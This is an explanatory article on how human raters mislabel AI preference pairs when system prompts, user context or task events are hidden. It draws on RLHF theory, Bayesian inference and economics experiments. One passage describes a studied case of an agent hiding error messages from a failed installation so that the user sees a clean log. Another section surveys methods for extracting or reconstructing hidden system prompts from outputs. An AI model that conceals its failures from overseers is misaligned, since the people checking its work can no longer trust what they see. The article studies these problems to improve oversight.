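# Human raters' errors in AI preference feedback when prompts and conditions are hidden

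## How preference feedback is collected and what raters do not see

Companies that build AI language models train them partly on human judgments of which of two outputs is better. The raters who make these judgments usually have less information than the model had. They may read a question and two answers without seeing the instructions a business gave the model, or without knowing who asked the question and why. These facts can change which answer is better. The answers also contain clues to them. For example, a homework assistant that gives a hint when it could easily have given a full solution may have been instructed to tutor. A rater who misses such a clue may prefer an output they would reject if they knew the facts, and training can teach the model that mistake.

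A *hidden prompt* is any part of the model's input that the rater does not see. A *hidden condition* is anything else the rater does not see about how, or for whom, the model produced the output, such as the user's circumstances or what happened during a task.

### The three training steps

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method for using such judgments to shape a model's behaviour. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes it as starting with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on curated prompts and responses. Three steps follow.

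The developer begins by collecting preference pairs, each consisting of two outputs for one prompt and a label recording which output the rater preferred. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for example on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary signal before training. The preferred output may be incorrect, since the rater only has to judge it better than the other output shown.

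Next the developer fits a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an output and returns a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, write in terms of a utility u:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

Suppose output a has a utility of 2 and output b a utility of 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) about 2.72, so the formula predicts that raters choose a with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or 73%. Utilities of 12 and 11 would also give 73%, because the probability depends only on the difference. Equal utilities give 50%. In practice the utilities are unknown and have to be estimated from the labels. An optimiser adjusts the estimates until the recorded choices are as probable as possible. If 73 of 100 raters chose a, its estimated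 utility would be about one point higher than b's.

In the last step, the developer trains the language model, called the policy, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input. Training makes high-scoring outputs more probable, while a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from. The procedure does not check the labels against the facts that the raters lacked. If most raters preferred the wrong output, the reward model learns to score it higher and the policy learns to produce it.

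### What raters receive in practice

Developers publish little about how they collect preference feedback. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. The largest recent human datasets released alongside models are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published the guidelines for one of these, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, along with more than 40,000 labelled comparisons.

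The prompts come from WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, two collections of conversations that people other than the raters had with chatbots. Two models from a pool of seventeen answered each prompt. Three to five raters then read the conversation and both responses, marked a preference on a six-step scale and justified it in a sentence or two. Raters could check facts with a search engine but could not consult the user. The guidelines treat every conversation as self-contained, so the assistant is assumed to have no access to earlier chats with the same user or to files whose content does not appear in the text.

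Raters also did not see the assistant's original earlier turns. Wang and colleagues wanted no ChatGPT text in their data, so they had models from the same pool of seventeen write new versions of those turns and showed raters only these. A user's follow-up message can therefore respond to an answer the rater never reads. The team looked through about a hundred such conversations beforehand and concluded that unnatural ones were rare.

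More of the process is hidden when raters compare research reports. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hired sixteen raters with at least a master's degree to compare long reports that AI systems had compiled from web searches. The rating page shows the query and two finished reports with their citations. It has no field for the searches, and the researchers remove model names and generation settings.

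Some evaluations of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by calling other software, show raters much more. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents complete tasks, shows raters full transcripts, the task scenario and the grading rubric, because they sometimes need the background to judge whether an extra tool call was a necessary check. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gave three experts the same information as a language-model judge, so that unequal information could not explain any disagreement between the experts and the judge. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) provides the agent's tool list and the policy it had to follow, but behind buttons that start closed. It tells raters that most pairs do not require opening them and that about a minute per pair should be enough, so raters can judge without seeing this information.

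Withholding information from raters is often deliberate and sensible, because a rater who knows which company's model wrote a report may favour a familiar name. It becomes a problem when the missing fact would change which output is better.

### Four things that can stay hidden

The system prompt is text that an operator, Anthropic's term for someone who develops products on its platform, places ahead of the conversation. One system prompt that Anthropic has published for Claude states that the model does not give instructions on how to use the web application. Suppose a user asks where to find a setting, and Claude declines to explain. A rater who cannot see the system prompt cannot tell that Claude is complying with it, so the reply looks like a refusal to answer an easy question. To test the effect of removing a system prompt, the programmer Simon Willison asked Claude Opus 4 what model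 it was through the programming interface, where the app's system prompt does not apply. The answer was much less specific.

How much a hidden system prompt matters depends on what the rater judges. Chang and colleagues secretly steered their agents with added instructions, for example to be cold toward the customer, and did not list these instructions among the documents for raters. Their raters judged which conversation was friendlier, and a cold reply is unfriendly whatever caused it. If they had been asked which agent served its operator better, the added instructions could have reversed the answer.

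Raters who judge other people's prompts do not see who the user is or why they are asking. The standard example is a medical question, where the better response may depend on whether the user is a doctor (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*). In their formal model, a prompt only partly specifies the user's intent, so the rater first infers an intent and then chooses the output that serves it. Wang and colleagues tell raters to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, but raters still judge technical questions that could come from a novice or an engineer.

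Raters who write their own prompts know what those prompts are for. Participants in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) wrote some of their own prompts after a round of ready-made ones. However, Lambert lists as an open question whether prompt writers should also label the responses, since they may reward flattery.

Raters cannot easily tell from a response what the model was able to do. The reply "I cannot open that link" is honest if the model has no internet access but poor if it does. Wang and colleagues have raters skip any task that needs abilities the models "may not have", such as browsing, reading files on the host computer or knowing today's date. Raters must still tick a box when a response contains an "unwarranted refusal", so for the remaining tasks they have to decide what the model could have done.

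Raters may also not see the tool calls and other events behind a final answer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, observe that ChatGPT users give thumbs up or down without seeing the web pages that the model read. In their worked example, an agent installs software and sends the error messages where the user will not see them. When no error message appears, the user cannot tell whether the agent left the system untouched or hid the error from a failed installation. Raters for *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about agents that leak sensitive information, compare only two candidate final actions, but they first read a story that gives them some of the background.

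### The rater's gap and the reward model's gap

A fact can be missing when the rater chooses a label or when the reward model learns from that label, and the literature uses overlapping terms for these two gaps. Siththaranjan and colleagues define *hidden context* as information that affects the label but does not reach the reward model. In their hypothetical example, customers of a college-admissions chatbot say whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Each student knows their family's income, but the reward model receives only the request and the response, so the preferences of the richer majority determine the score. They list "partial observability" as one source of hidden context, meaning that the human observes something that the AI system does not.

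Lang and colleagues use the same phrase for the reverse case, where the human observes too little, and describe the two papers as complementary. In their model, the learning algorithm assigns values to complete sequences of events, including hidden errors, while the human compares only the visible logs.

| | The reward model or judge has the fact | The reward model lacks the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The rater has the fact** | Human experts and the model judge receive the same task records (*MM-ToolSandBox*; evaluation only) | Students know their income, but the reward model does not (Siththaranjan and colleagues) |
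| **The rater lacks the fact** | The learning algorithm has the full course of an installation, but the human sees only the log (Lang and colleagues) | Neither has the original chatbot answer to which the user was replying (Wang and colleagues) |

Closing one gap does not close the other. Take the homework assistant again. If a developer gives the reward model the system prompt but leaves the raters without it, the reward model learns the raters' mistaken preference for full solutions and ties it to that very system prompt. If raters see the system prompt and the reward model does not, the labels are sound but appear to conflict: hints win on the tutoring site, solutions win elsewhere, and one score has to cover both. (Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores then follow a voting rule called the Borda count.)

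One gap can also create another. A rater who cannot see the system prompt may guess what it says, and that guess can affect the label. Nobody records the guess, so the reward model lacks context that influenced the label.

### Inference errors, noise, carelessness and taste

A rater makes an inference error when they draw the wrong conclusion, or none, about the hidden prompt or condition. A rater who is attentive, consistent and clear about what makes a good answer can still apply that standard to the wrong situation.

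In the Bradley-Terry model, random noise shrinks the preferred response's lead, while hiding an instruction from raters can reverse it. Suppose that 70% of raters who can see the tutoring instruction would choose the hint over the full solution. The hint's fitted score is then 0.85 higher. If a quarter of the labels were coin flips, the hint's share would drop to 65% and its lead to 0.62. But if the instruction were hidden and only 30% of raters chose the hint, the full solution would lead by 0.85. Collecting more labels would not correct this error. It would only make the estimate of 30% more precise, with the standard error falling from about 4.6 percentage points with 100 labels to about half a point with 10,000.

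Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that errors tend to average out when they are independent and centred on a stable preference, whereas a persistent shift in one direction survives aggregation even if the raters work independently. They write about raters under stress, for which they offer a hypothesis and no data, but the argument holds for any shared cause, including a system prompt that none of the raters see.

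Real labels are noisy. Ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) judged the same response pairs again after three days and favoured the same response as before in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Raters are also careless often enough to need screening. The same study discarded 151 of 972 judgments for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. Lv and colleagues flag any pair that a rater finishes in under three minutes and mix in test pairs with known answers. A diligent rater who lacks a relevant fact would pass such checks, and if the people who wrote the test answers lacked it too, their answers would contain the same mistake.

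Filtering labels by agreement could make matters worse. Wang and colleagues keep the three labels for each task that agree best and drop the outliers, which helps produce an agreement statistic of 0.89 (a weighted Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect). This is a reasonable defence against sloppy work, but when most raters overlook a clue in the output and one catches it, the filter drops the correct label.

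Differences in taste are not errors. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* told its 3,603 participants to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences, so disagreement between them can be exactly what the researchers want to record. In other studies, the cause of disagreement is ambiguous. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement of only about 65% between raters on binary comparisons and attribute it partly to unstated context. Two raters with identical tastes can disagree if one imagines that the user is a doctor and the other imagines a worried parent.

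Consistency also cannot show whether a rating reflects a difference in taste or an inference error. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares how much a rater's scores vary within one theme with how much they vary across that rater's other prompts, and treats low variation within the theme as evidence of a valid preference. But a rater who makes the same wrong assumption every time would also score well on this measure. Giving the rater the missing fact should distinguish the two, because it should correct an inference error but leave a difference in taste unchanged.

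## What an output reveals about the prompt behind it

Raters who cannot see a prompt can still infer something about it from the output, because models answer different prompts differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, determines how much they can infer. Comparing real raters with an ideal rater who follows the rule separates wrong labels caused by poor reasoning from those caused by facts that cannot be inferred from the output.

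### The ideal inference

A *Bayesian rater* is an ideal rater who treats the output as evidence about the hidden prompt, in the proportion that probability theory requires. They start with a prior, which assigns a probability to each prompt the model might have received. After reading the output, they update it:

P(prompt | output) ∝ P(output | prompt) × P(prompt)

The vertical bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output | prompt), the likelihood, is the probability that the model would produce this output given that prompt. For each possible prompt, the rater multiplies the likelihood by the prior, then divides each product by the sum of all the products so that the probabilities add up to 1. The updated probabilities are called the posterior.

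The rater then compares outputs by expected value. For each output, they multiply its value under each prompt by the posterior probability of that prompt and add the results. Judging an output only under the most likely prompt would be a mistake, because an answer that is mildly useful under that prompt may be dangerous under a less likely one.

A *naive rater* also compares expected values but weights them by the prior probability of each hidden prompt. Such a rater may know how common each prompt is but fails to update those probabilities after reading the output.

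### The pharmacist example

Suppose a chatbot answers questions about medicines, and in 10% of cases a hidden prompt says that the user is a pharmacist. The chatbot either gives detailed dosages or tells the user to see the leaflet. It gives detailed dosages 80% of the time with that prompt and 5% of the time without it. Detailed dosages are worth +1 to a pharmacist and −1 to anyone else, who might misuse them. "See the leaflet" is worth 0 to everyone.

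A rater sees a detailed answer from the model next to a stock leaflet sentence that the developer puts into every comparison. Because the stock sentence appears whoever is asking, only the detailed answer is evidence about the user. Out of 1,000 users, 100 are pharmacists, and 80 of them get detailed dosages. Of the other 900 users, 45 do. Pharmacists therefore receive 80 of the 125 detailed answers, or 64%.

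The Bayesian rater values the detailed answer at 0.64 × 1 + 0.36 × (−1) = +0.28 and prefers it to the leaflet. The naive rater still thinks there is a 10% chance that the user is a pharmacist, values the detailed answer at 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80, and rejects it.

The same calculation is shorter in odds. Before the rater reads anything, the odds that the user is a pharmacist are 1 to 9. The model is 16 times as likely to give detailed dosages to a pharmacist as to someone else (0.8 / 0.05), so the odds become 16 to 9, which is again a probability of 64%.

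This reasoning does not let a rater excuse every output by imagining a prompt that would justify it, because the excuse depends on how the model treats other users. If the model gave detailed dosages to 80% of all users, pharmacists or not, a detailed answer would be no evidence of who was asking. The Bayesian rater would still put the chance of a pharmacist at 10% and reject the answer, as the naive rater does. The choice also depends on the stakes. If the harm of detailed dosages to other users were 2 instead of 1, their expected value would be 0.64 − 0.72 = −0.08, and the Bayesian rater would choose the leaflet despite believing that the user is probably a pharmacist.

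### Degrees of neglect

A real rater may notice a clue and give it too little weight. Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed a way to measure such partial neglect in *Cursed Equilibrium*. They wanted to explain the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to overpay for something of uncertain value. A winning bidder should realise that the others bid less partly because they had less favourable information, but many overlook this.

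In their model, people correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on what the others know. Cursedness, written χ (chi), measures this mistake. A person with cursedness χ believes that with probability χ the others follow their average behavior regardless of what they know, and that with probability 1 − χ they act on their information.

Eyster and Rabin illustrate this with a used car priced at $1,000. The car is equally likely to be a lemon, worth nothing to anyone, or a good car, worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and will sell only a lemon at that price, so a rational buyer refuses. A fully cursed buyer (χ = 1) thinks the seller's willingness to sell is unrelated to the car's quality, so he values the car at $1,500 and buys it. More generally, a buyer values the car at $1,500 × χ and mistakenly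 buys it whenever χ is above two-thirds.

Eyster and Rabin show that their assumption leads to a simple formula for beliefs, which carries over directly to raters:

belief = χ × prior + (1 − χ) × posterior

This gives the Bayesian rater at χ = 0 and the naive rater at χ = 1. A rater with χ = 0.5 knows that the model gives detailed dosages in 12.5% of all cases but underestimates how much this rate differs between users. They think that pharmacists get such answers 46% of the time instead of 80%, and other users 9% instead of 5%. After reading a detailed answer, they put the chance that the user is a pharmacist at 37%, halfway between the naive rater's 10% and the Bayesian rater's 64%, and they reject the answer.

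The rater prefers the detailed answer to the leaflet only if their belief exceeds 50%. In this example the belief is 0.64 − 0.54χ, so the rater chooses the leaflet once χ exceeds about 0.26. A rater can therefore move almost three-quarters of the way from the prior to the correct belief and still choose the wrong answer. When Eyster and Rabin reanalysed laboratory experiments on trading, auctions and voting, any χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted the data better than full rationality, with one exception. Those experiments did not involve rating text, so they do not establish a value of χ for raters.

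The formula applies whenever the model's behaviour depends on something the rater cannot see, even if the model is not a strategic opponent like the car seller. Eyster and Rabin also prove that neglect is harmless in two situations, and both have counterparts in rating. The first is when people act the same whatever they know, as when a model ignores its system prompt. The second is when the hidden information does not affect the payoff, and the friendliness judgments that Chang and colleagues collected are close to this case.

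Eyster and Rabin defend their formula mainly as a practical tool for fitting data and doubt that a theory of learning could justify its exact form for intermediate values of χ. They do suggest that complete neglect might arise when newcomers to a game see the actions of many earlier players but not the payoffs, and give no thought to those players' motives. Raters who judge hundreds of outputs without learning which prompts produced them are in a similar position, because they can learn that detailed dosages are rare without learning who receives them.

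### When both answers come from the model

The stock leaflet answer made the example simpler than most preference data. Usually both outputs in a pair are responses to the same prompt, so both are evidence about it. Suppose the developer instead samples two answers for each user, and one is detailed while the other refers to the leaflet.

Such a mixed pair occurs with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 if the user is a pharmacist, and 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095 if not. We multiply by 2 because either answer can come first. Among 10,000 users, the 1,000 pharmacists produce 320 mixed pairs and the 9,000 others produce 855. The chance that a mixed pair belongs to a pharmacist is 320 / 1,175, or about 27%. The leaflet answer cancels most of the evidence from the detailed one, because the model rarely sends a pharmacist to the leaflet.

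At 27%, the detailed answer has an expected value of about −0.46, so even the Bayesian rater rejects it. This label is wrong in the 27% of mixed pairs where the user is a pharmacist. The naive rater gives the same labels and so makes the same mistakes.

| | Detailed answer against a stock leaflet answer | One detailed and one leaflet answer, both from the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater who sees the prompt** | Picks the better answer every time | Picks the better answer every time |
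| **Bayesian rater** | Picks the detailed answer; wrong in 36% of pairs | Picks the leaflet; wrong in 27% of pairs |
| **Naive rater** | Picks the leaflet; wrong in 64% of pairs | Picks the leaflet; wrong in 27% of pairs |

The difference between the naive and the Bayesian rater measures inference error. It is 28 percentage points when the leaflet answer is a stock sentence and zero when both answers come from the model. The Bayesian rater's remaining mistakes, 36% and 27%, come from missing information. Training raters to reason better could remove the 28 points but none of these remaining mistakes, while showing raters the prompt would remove them all.

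A rater who draws only half of the inference can make more errors than one who draws none. A rater might correctly read the detailed answer as a sign of a pharmacist but forget that the leaflet answer is also evidence. They would then put the probability of a pharmacist at 64%, choose the detailed answer, and be wrong in 73% of mixed pairs. A rater who never thought about the hidden prompt would be wrong in only 27%.

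A more reliable model does not necessarily make mixed pairs more informative. Suppose the model gave detailed dosages to 95% of pharmacists and 5% of other users. One detailed answer would be strong evidence, multiplying the odds that the user is a pharmacist by 19. But a mixed pair would contain one typical answer and one rare one for either kind of user. It would be equally likely in both cases, so the rater's estimate that the user is a pharmacist would stay at 10%.

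Real answers differ in more than one respect, so a pair can be more informative than this. Both answers might use professional abbreviations or assume that the reader has a dispensing system, and the two clues would then reinforce each other. Similarly, if the homework assistant produced both a hint and a full solution under the same hidden prompt, the solution would be evidence against the theory that an operator told it to tutor, but a patient, teacherly tone in both answers would be evidence for it.

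### What the rater has to know

To apply Bayes' rule, a rater needs a prior over prompts and must know how the model responds to each. The example supplied both as exact numbers, which no rater has. A developer may know what share of its traffic comes from health services, and an operator knows its own system prompt, but a rater who receives an isolated conversation has to guess.

Small errors in these guesses can change the label. In the stock leaflet example, suppose a rater reasons perfectly but thinks that only 5% of users are pharmacists. After reading the detailed answer, they put the chance that the user is a pharmacist at 46% and reject it. They also reject it if they have the right prior but think the model gives detailed dosages to 10% of other users instead of 5%, which puts the chance at 47%. A single label therefore cannot show that a rater is cursed. To find out, a researcher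 would have to ask what the rater believed about the user and the model beforehand, and how much the output changed those beliefs.

The rater also has to think of the right possibilities. A rater who never considers that the user might be a pharmacist in effect gives that possibility a prior of zero, which no evidence can raise. The right possibilities are hard to think of because system prompts can contain almost anything, including a persona, a word limit, a ban on naming competitors, or a rule for one product.

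It is also hard to know how the model behaves, because developers train successive versions, and each may follow its prompts more or less faithfully than the last. If a new version gives detailed dosages to 10% of ordinary users, an ideal rater would reject the same answer they would have accepted from the old version. Some datasets also mix models. An ideal rater for Wang and colleagues would need to know how each of the seventeen models behaves or, without model names, average over them. A rater who misjudges what a model can do will also misread its outputs, for instance by assuming it was instructed not to do something that it is unable to do.

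### How much machines can recover from outputs

This reasoning can help only if outputs contain enough traces of their prompts. Computer scientists have measured those traces, mostly because companies want to keep system prompts secret and users want to keep personal information private. Their results show how much information outputs contain about their prompts, but not how much of it a person would notice.

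How much an output reveals about its prompt depends heavily on the task. In *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) wrote three system prompts for each of eight standard test sets: an original, a paraphrase of it, and an unrelated prompt from the same field. They collected 288,000 responses from four models and converted them into numerical representations of their meaning. Leaving out one test set that had loaded incorrectly, the choice of prompt explained 24.4% of the variation in the outputs on average. It explained 42.9% for school mathematics problems, where a model can lay out its steps in many ways, but only 1.7% for exam questions that mostly have one standard answer. A rater may therefore be able to infer almost nothing about the prompt from a short factual reply.

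Chen and colleagues also tested whether they could tell from outputs that someone had copied a system prompt. A comparison based on one query correctly identified a copy 78.6% of the time, while a majority vote over 25 queries did so more than 99.9% of the time. Raters normally see the response to only one query. The test was also easier than a rater's task, because it included sample outputs from the original prompt and from an unrelated one, and the only question was which samples the suspect outputs resembled more. On a task with short, structured answers, adding one sentence that asked for a formal academic tone reduced detection almost to chance.

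Other researchers try to reconstruct the prompt itself. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) showed that a model's probabilities for the next word contain a surprising amount of information about the text before it. Raters never see these probabilities, but in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) reconstructed prompts from the text of the outputs alone. They trained a second model to estimate the probability of a prompt given a set of outputs, the same quantity that the Bayesian rater computes. With 64 outputs per prompt from a Llama 2 chat model, this model recovered 21% of prompts word for word, and its reconstructions were usually close in meaning to the originals. The reconstructions were worse when it had fewer outputs.

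Later methods need less text. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) recovered about 10% of user prompts exactly from a single output. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict each word from those that follow it, so that it could work back from a response to the prompt. It recovered 65% of short prompts exactly for a small Qwen model and 17% for a larger Llama 2 model, but the recovered prompts were about equally close in meaning to the originals, scoring 86 and 84 out of 100.

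The inverse model behind these figures had an advantage that raters lack. Suhail and colleagues trained it on text generated by the Qwen model, then on 400 example prompts with their responses. In Bayesian terms, this training gave it a sense of which prompts are common (the prior) and extensive exposure to how Qwen responds to them (the likelihood). When they applied it to responses from GPT-4o, which it had not trained on, it recovered far fewer prompts exactly, although it often recovered their general meaning.

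User prompts are also easier to reconstruct because answers tend to repeat the question, though raters can usually see the question anyway. System prompts are longer and show less clearly in the output. Ye and colleagues recovered only 0.4% of them exactly, even with eight outputs for each, but a language-model judge gave the reconstructions a score of 94 for similarity in meaning. Zhang and colleagues had extracted system prompts by asking questions such as what the assistant could do and how it differed from ChatGPT. An answer to a homework question is likely to reveal much less about the system prompt.

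Neither measure quite fits a rater's needs. Exact recovery is too strict, because the better answer in the pharmacist example depends on only one fact in the prompt. Similarity in meaning may be too lenient. "Give full solutions to homework problems" and "never give full solutions to homework problems" share a topic and most of their words, but they reverse which answer is better.

No method can always recover a prompt from its output alone, because different prompts sometimes lead to the same output. Ye and colleagues give the example of "3−1" and "1+1", which both yield "2". Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) note in *GPT, But Backwards* that different inputs do produce different internal states in a model, so someone with access to those states could in principle recover the input. A rater reads only the output text, which lacks much of that detail.

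### Inferring a single fact about the user

The nearest machine equivalent of the pharmacist example is a test by Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *InferPriv*. They gave AI assistants a memory of a fictional user that included three records pointing to one sensitive fact, such as diabetes, pregnancy or money trouble. The assistant then answered a routine message that didn't require that fact, such as one about a hotel booking or a company dinner. A second language model guessed the sensitive fact from only the message and the reply.

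Huang and colleagues generated five replies in each case and counted a success if the second model's first guess was right for any of them. To exclude lucky guesses and clues from the rest of the memory, they subtracted the success rate for the same users without the sensitive records. The remaining rate ranged from 17% to 60%, depending on the assistant. Some of these replies named the condition outright. When the researchers told the assistants to protect privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol never named one, but the second model still identified it in 21% of cases after the same subtraction.

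The clues were ordinary requests. Assistants asked for low-sodium food for users with high blood pressure, blackout curtains and a room away from the lifts for users with insomnia, and a refrigerator for medication for users with diabetes. A reader who doesn't know the user's condition could find these requests odd or fussy, even though the condition easily explains them. A rater comparing two replies to the hotel might well mark down the one that asks about the refrigerator.

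The steps an agent takes can also be revealing. *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?* (2026) compared guesses about a user's profile made with and without a log of the requests an agent sent to other software. Guesses based only on prior expectations were correct 18% of the time. Accuracy rose to 26% with the log from one type of task and to 33% with linked logs from four types. Raters who see only a final report, like those who worked for Lv and colleagues, lack this evidence, so even an ideal rater in their position would have less to reason from.

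## Why people do not draw the inference

Cursedness measures how much of an inference a person misses, but not why they miss it. Different causes call for different remedies. A rater who never thinks about the system prompt may need only a reminder, whereas one who thinks about it but cannot work out the probabilities needs an easier problem. Economists and psychologists have tested several explanations with subjects who voted, estimated averages, made investments or chose between applicants. None of these subjects rated AI outputs, so the results can only suggest how raters might go wrong.

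### Imagining what did not happen

To interpret a clue in an output, a rater has to imagine what the model would have done under another prompt. Many people fail at this kind of step even though they can do the rest of the reasoning. Niederle and Vespa (2023), in *Cognitive Limitations*, call this a failure of contingent thinking, in which a person chooses well when directed to the cases that matter but does not find those cases alone. One of their main examples is a voting experiment by Esponda and Vespa. A computer draws a ball from a jar of seven red and three blue balls, and a committee of the subject and two computer members votes on its colour. The subject wins a prize if the majority is right. The subject knows that one computer member always votes red and the other always votes for the true colour.

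The subject's vote matters only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. The subject should therefore vote blue, even though the ball is probably red. About 15% of subjects did. When the experimenters explained that the vote would count only if the computers disagreed, 54% voted blue. In a similar experiment, subjects saw the computers' votes before casting their own, and about three-quarters chose correctly when the computers disagreed. These subjects could evidently work out the ball's colour from the votes, yet only 20% chose correctly when they went back to voting without seeing them.

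People can also focus on one possible case and neglect another. In a second experiment from the review, a company is worth either 20 or 120 to its owner, with equal probability, and 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts any offer that covers the company's value. An offer of 120 always succeeds, and the buyer gains 60 or loses 90. An offer of 20 is better on average, although it succeeds only when the company is worth 20 to its owner, for a gain of 10. Only about 20% of subjects made the best offer for their attitude to risk. Those who offered 120 tended to mention the possible gain of 60 when they advised future participants, and largely ignored the loss. When the experimenters changed the problem so that both companies existed and the same offer went to each, the share of good offers more than doubled. A rater who reads a detailed dosage answer may likewise picture one user, such as a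 worried parent, and judge the answer for that person alone.

Raters have one advantage over the voters, because the output is already on their screen. Aina, Amelio and Brütt (2024), in *Contingent Belief Updating*, measured how much it helps to see the evidence first. They told 450 online subjects how many blue and orange balls each of two bags contained. A computer picked a bag at random and drew one ball from it, and the subjects estimated the probability that it had picked each bag. A third of the subjects saw the ball first, and their estimates were wrong by 7.2 percentage points on average. Another third gave their estimates in advance for one possible colour and were wrong by 11.2 points. The rest gave them in advance for both colours and were wrong by 9.6 points.

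All three groups drew too weak a conclusion from the ball. Aina and colleagues measure this with an exponent, α, on the likelihood ratio, the number by which evidence should multiply the odds. A Bayesian has an α of 1. The estimate was 0.76 for subjects who saw the ball and 0.63 for those who imagined a single colour. With an α of 0.76, a detailed answer in the pharmacist example would multiply the odds of a pharmacist by only 8.2 instead of 16. The rater would put the chance of a pharmacist at 48% instead of 64% and wrongly prefer the stock leaflet answer. This is only an illustration, because the two bags were equally likely, whereas pharmacists are rare. But the subjects who saw the ball also knew every probability, and their errors were still large enough to change a label.

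People who write rating guidelines decide in advance what raters should conclude from a refusal or a short reply, so they are closer to the subjects who had to imagine the ball. Thinking about both colours together removed the extra error only when a blue ball was as strong a sign of one bag as an orange ball was of the other. Prompts and outputs will rarely be so symmetrical. In the pharmacist example, a detailed answer multiplies the odds by 16, while a leaflet answer divides them by less than 5.

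These failures differ from the mistaken belief in Eyster and Rabin's model. A cursed bidder overpays because they think other people's bids reveal little, so telling them how the others bid should correct the mistake. In a test that Niederle and Vespa describe, Ivanov, Levin and Niederle had subjects bid in an auction against a computer that copied the subjects' own earlier bids. Many overbid about as much as before, even with those earlier bids in view. The auction was unusual, and Niederle and Vespa allow that cursedness may explain overbidding in more standard auctions. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that raters would draw the right inference if a developer simply told them how the model responds to different prompts.

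### Taking what is on the screen as the whole

Another explanation is that people treat the information they see as complete, or as typical of what they cannot see. Economists call the second mistake selection neglect. Enke (2020), in *What You See Is All There Is*, asked subjects to estimate the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Subjects saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed them all the remaining numbers that agreed with their guess, adding others only if fewer than three agreed. Subjects knew this rule and had to answer questions about it before they could start.

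In one task, subjects who had guessed "above" saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, which makes them 70 on average, so the best estimate was 660 / 6 = 110. Someone who averaged only the visible numbers would say 130. The 74 subjects who had to infer the missing numbers gave an average estimate of 119. Enke's control group of 38 saw a 70 in place of each missing number and gave an average estimate of 110.

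Over all eight tasks, the subjects who had to infer the missing numbers gave estimates that, as a group, were about halfway between the correct estimate and the average of the visible numbers. But few individuals consistently gave halfway answers. Across three versions of the experiment, about half the subjects used a consistent method, and 87% of those subjects either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely.

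If raters divide in the same way, their average cursedness does not predict their labels well. In the stock leaflet example, raters choose the leaflet if their cursedness is above about 0.26, so raters who all had a cursedness of 0.5 would all choose it. If half the raters had a cursedness of 0 and half had 1, the average would still be 0.5, but the labels would split evenly and the reward model would learn to give both answers the same score. A developer might mistake the even split for a difference in taste.

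Most of Enke's subjects could do the arithmetic. When asked for the average of ten numbers, all above 100 or all below it, almost 80% answered correctly. Enke also ran a version in which the computer chose at random which four of eight numbers to show, so subjects had no bias to correct. The best estimate then counts each missing number as 100, the average of all possible values. Many subjects again averaged only the visible numbers, which suggests that the missing ones did not come to mind at all.

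A rater who sees only a user's message and two replies could make the same mistake by treating that message as everything the model received. Enke's subjects knew that some numbers were missing, but raters may not even know whether there was a system prompt.

Selection can also distort what people learn from experience. In *Everyday econometricians*, Barron, Huck and Jehiel (2023) tested this with an investment game based on a model by Jehiel. A project succeeds if three ten-sided dice add up to at least 22. An investor sees one of the dice and decides whether to pay €1 for a chance of winning €3.40. The odds justify investing only on a 9 or 10, which comes up 20% of the time. Investors also see the results of past projects, but only those that other people funded after seeing a different die. These projects did better than average because the other investors mostly paid when their own die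 was high. According to the model, people who treat this record as representative of all projects will end up investing on a 6 or higher.

The laboratory version had 192 subjects and ran for twenty rounds. A quarter of the subjects saw the results of all past projects, including those others had turned down, and by the last five rounds they invested 28% of the time. Subjects who saw only funded projects invested 36% of the time. In another group, a computer that funded only successful projects replaced one of every three investors, and the human subjects invested 42% of the time. The computer's better choices made the visible record more misleading. Selection explains only part of the excess investment, since even subjects who saw the full record invested more often than the odds justified.

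In an online version, each subject also chose among lotteries with stated probabilities. One set used the correct chances of success, and another used the chances that a naive reader of the past record would infer. This let Barron and colleagues compare each person's investments with the same person's choices under each belief. Of 202 subjects in the main version, 47% invested exactly as they did with the naive probabilities, and only 3% exactly as they did with the correct ones. Another 33% were partly naive or invested even more than naive beliefs would justify.

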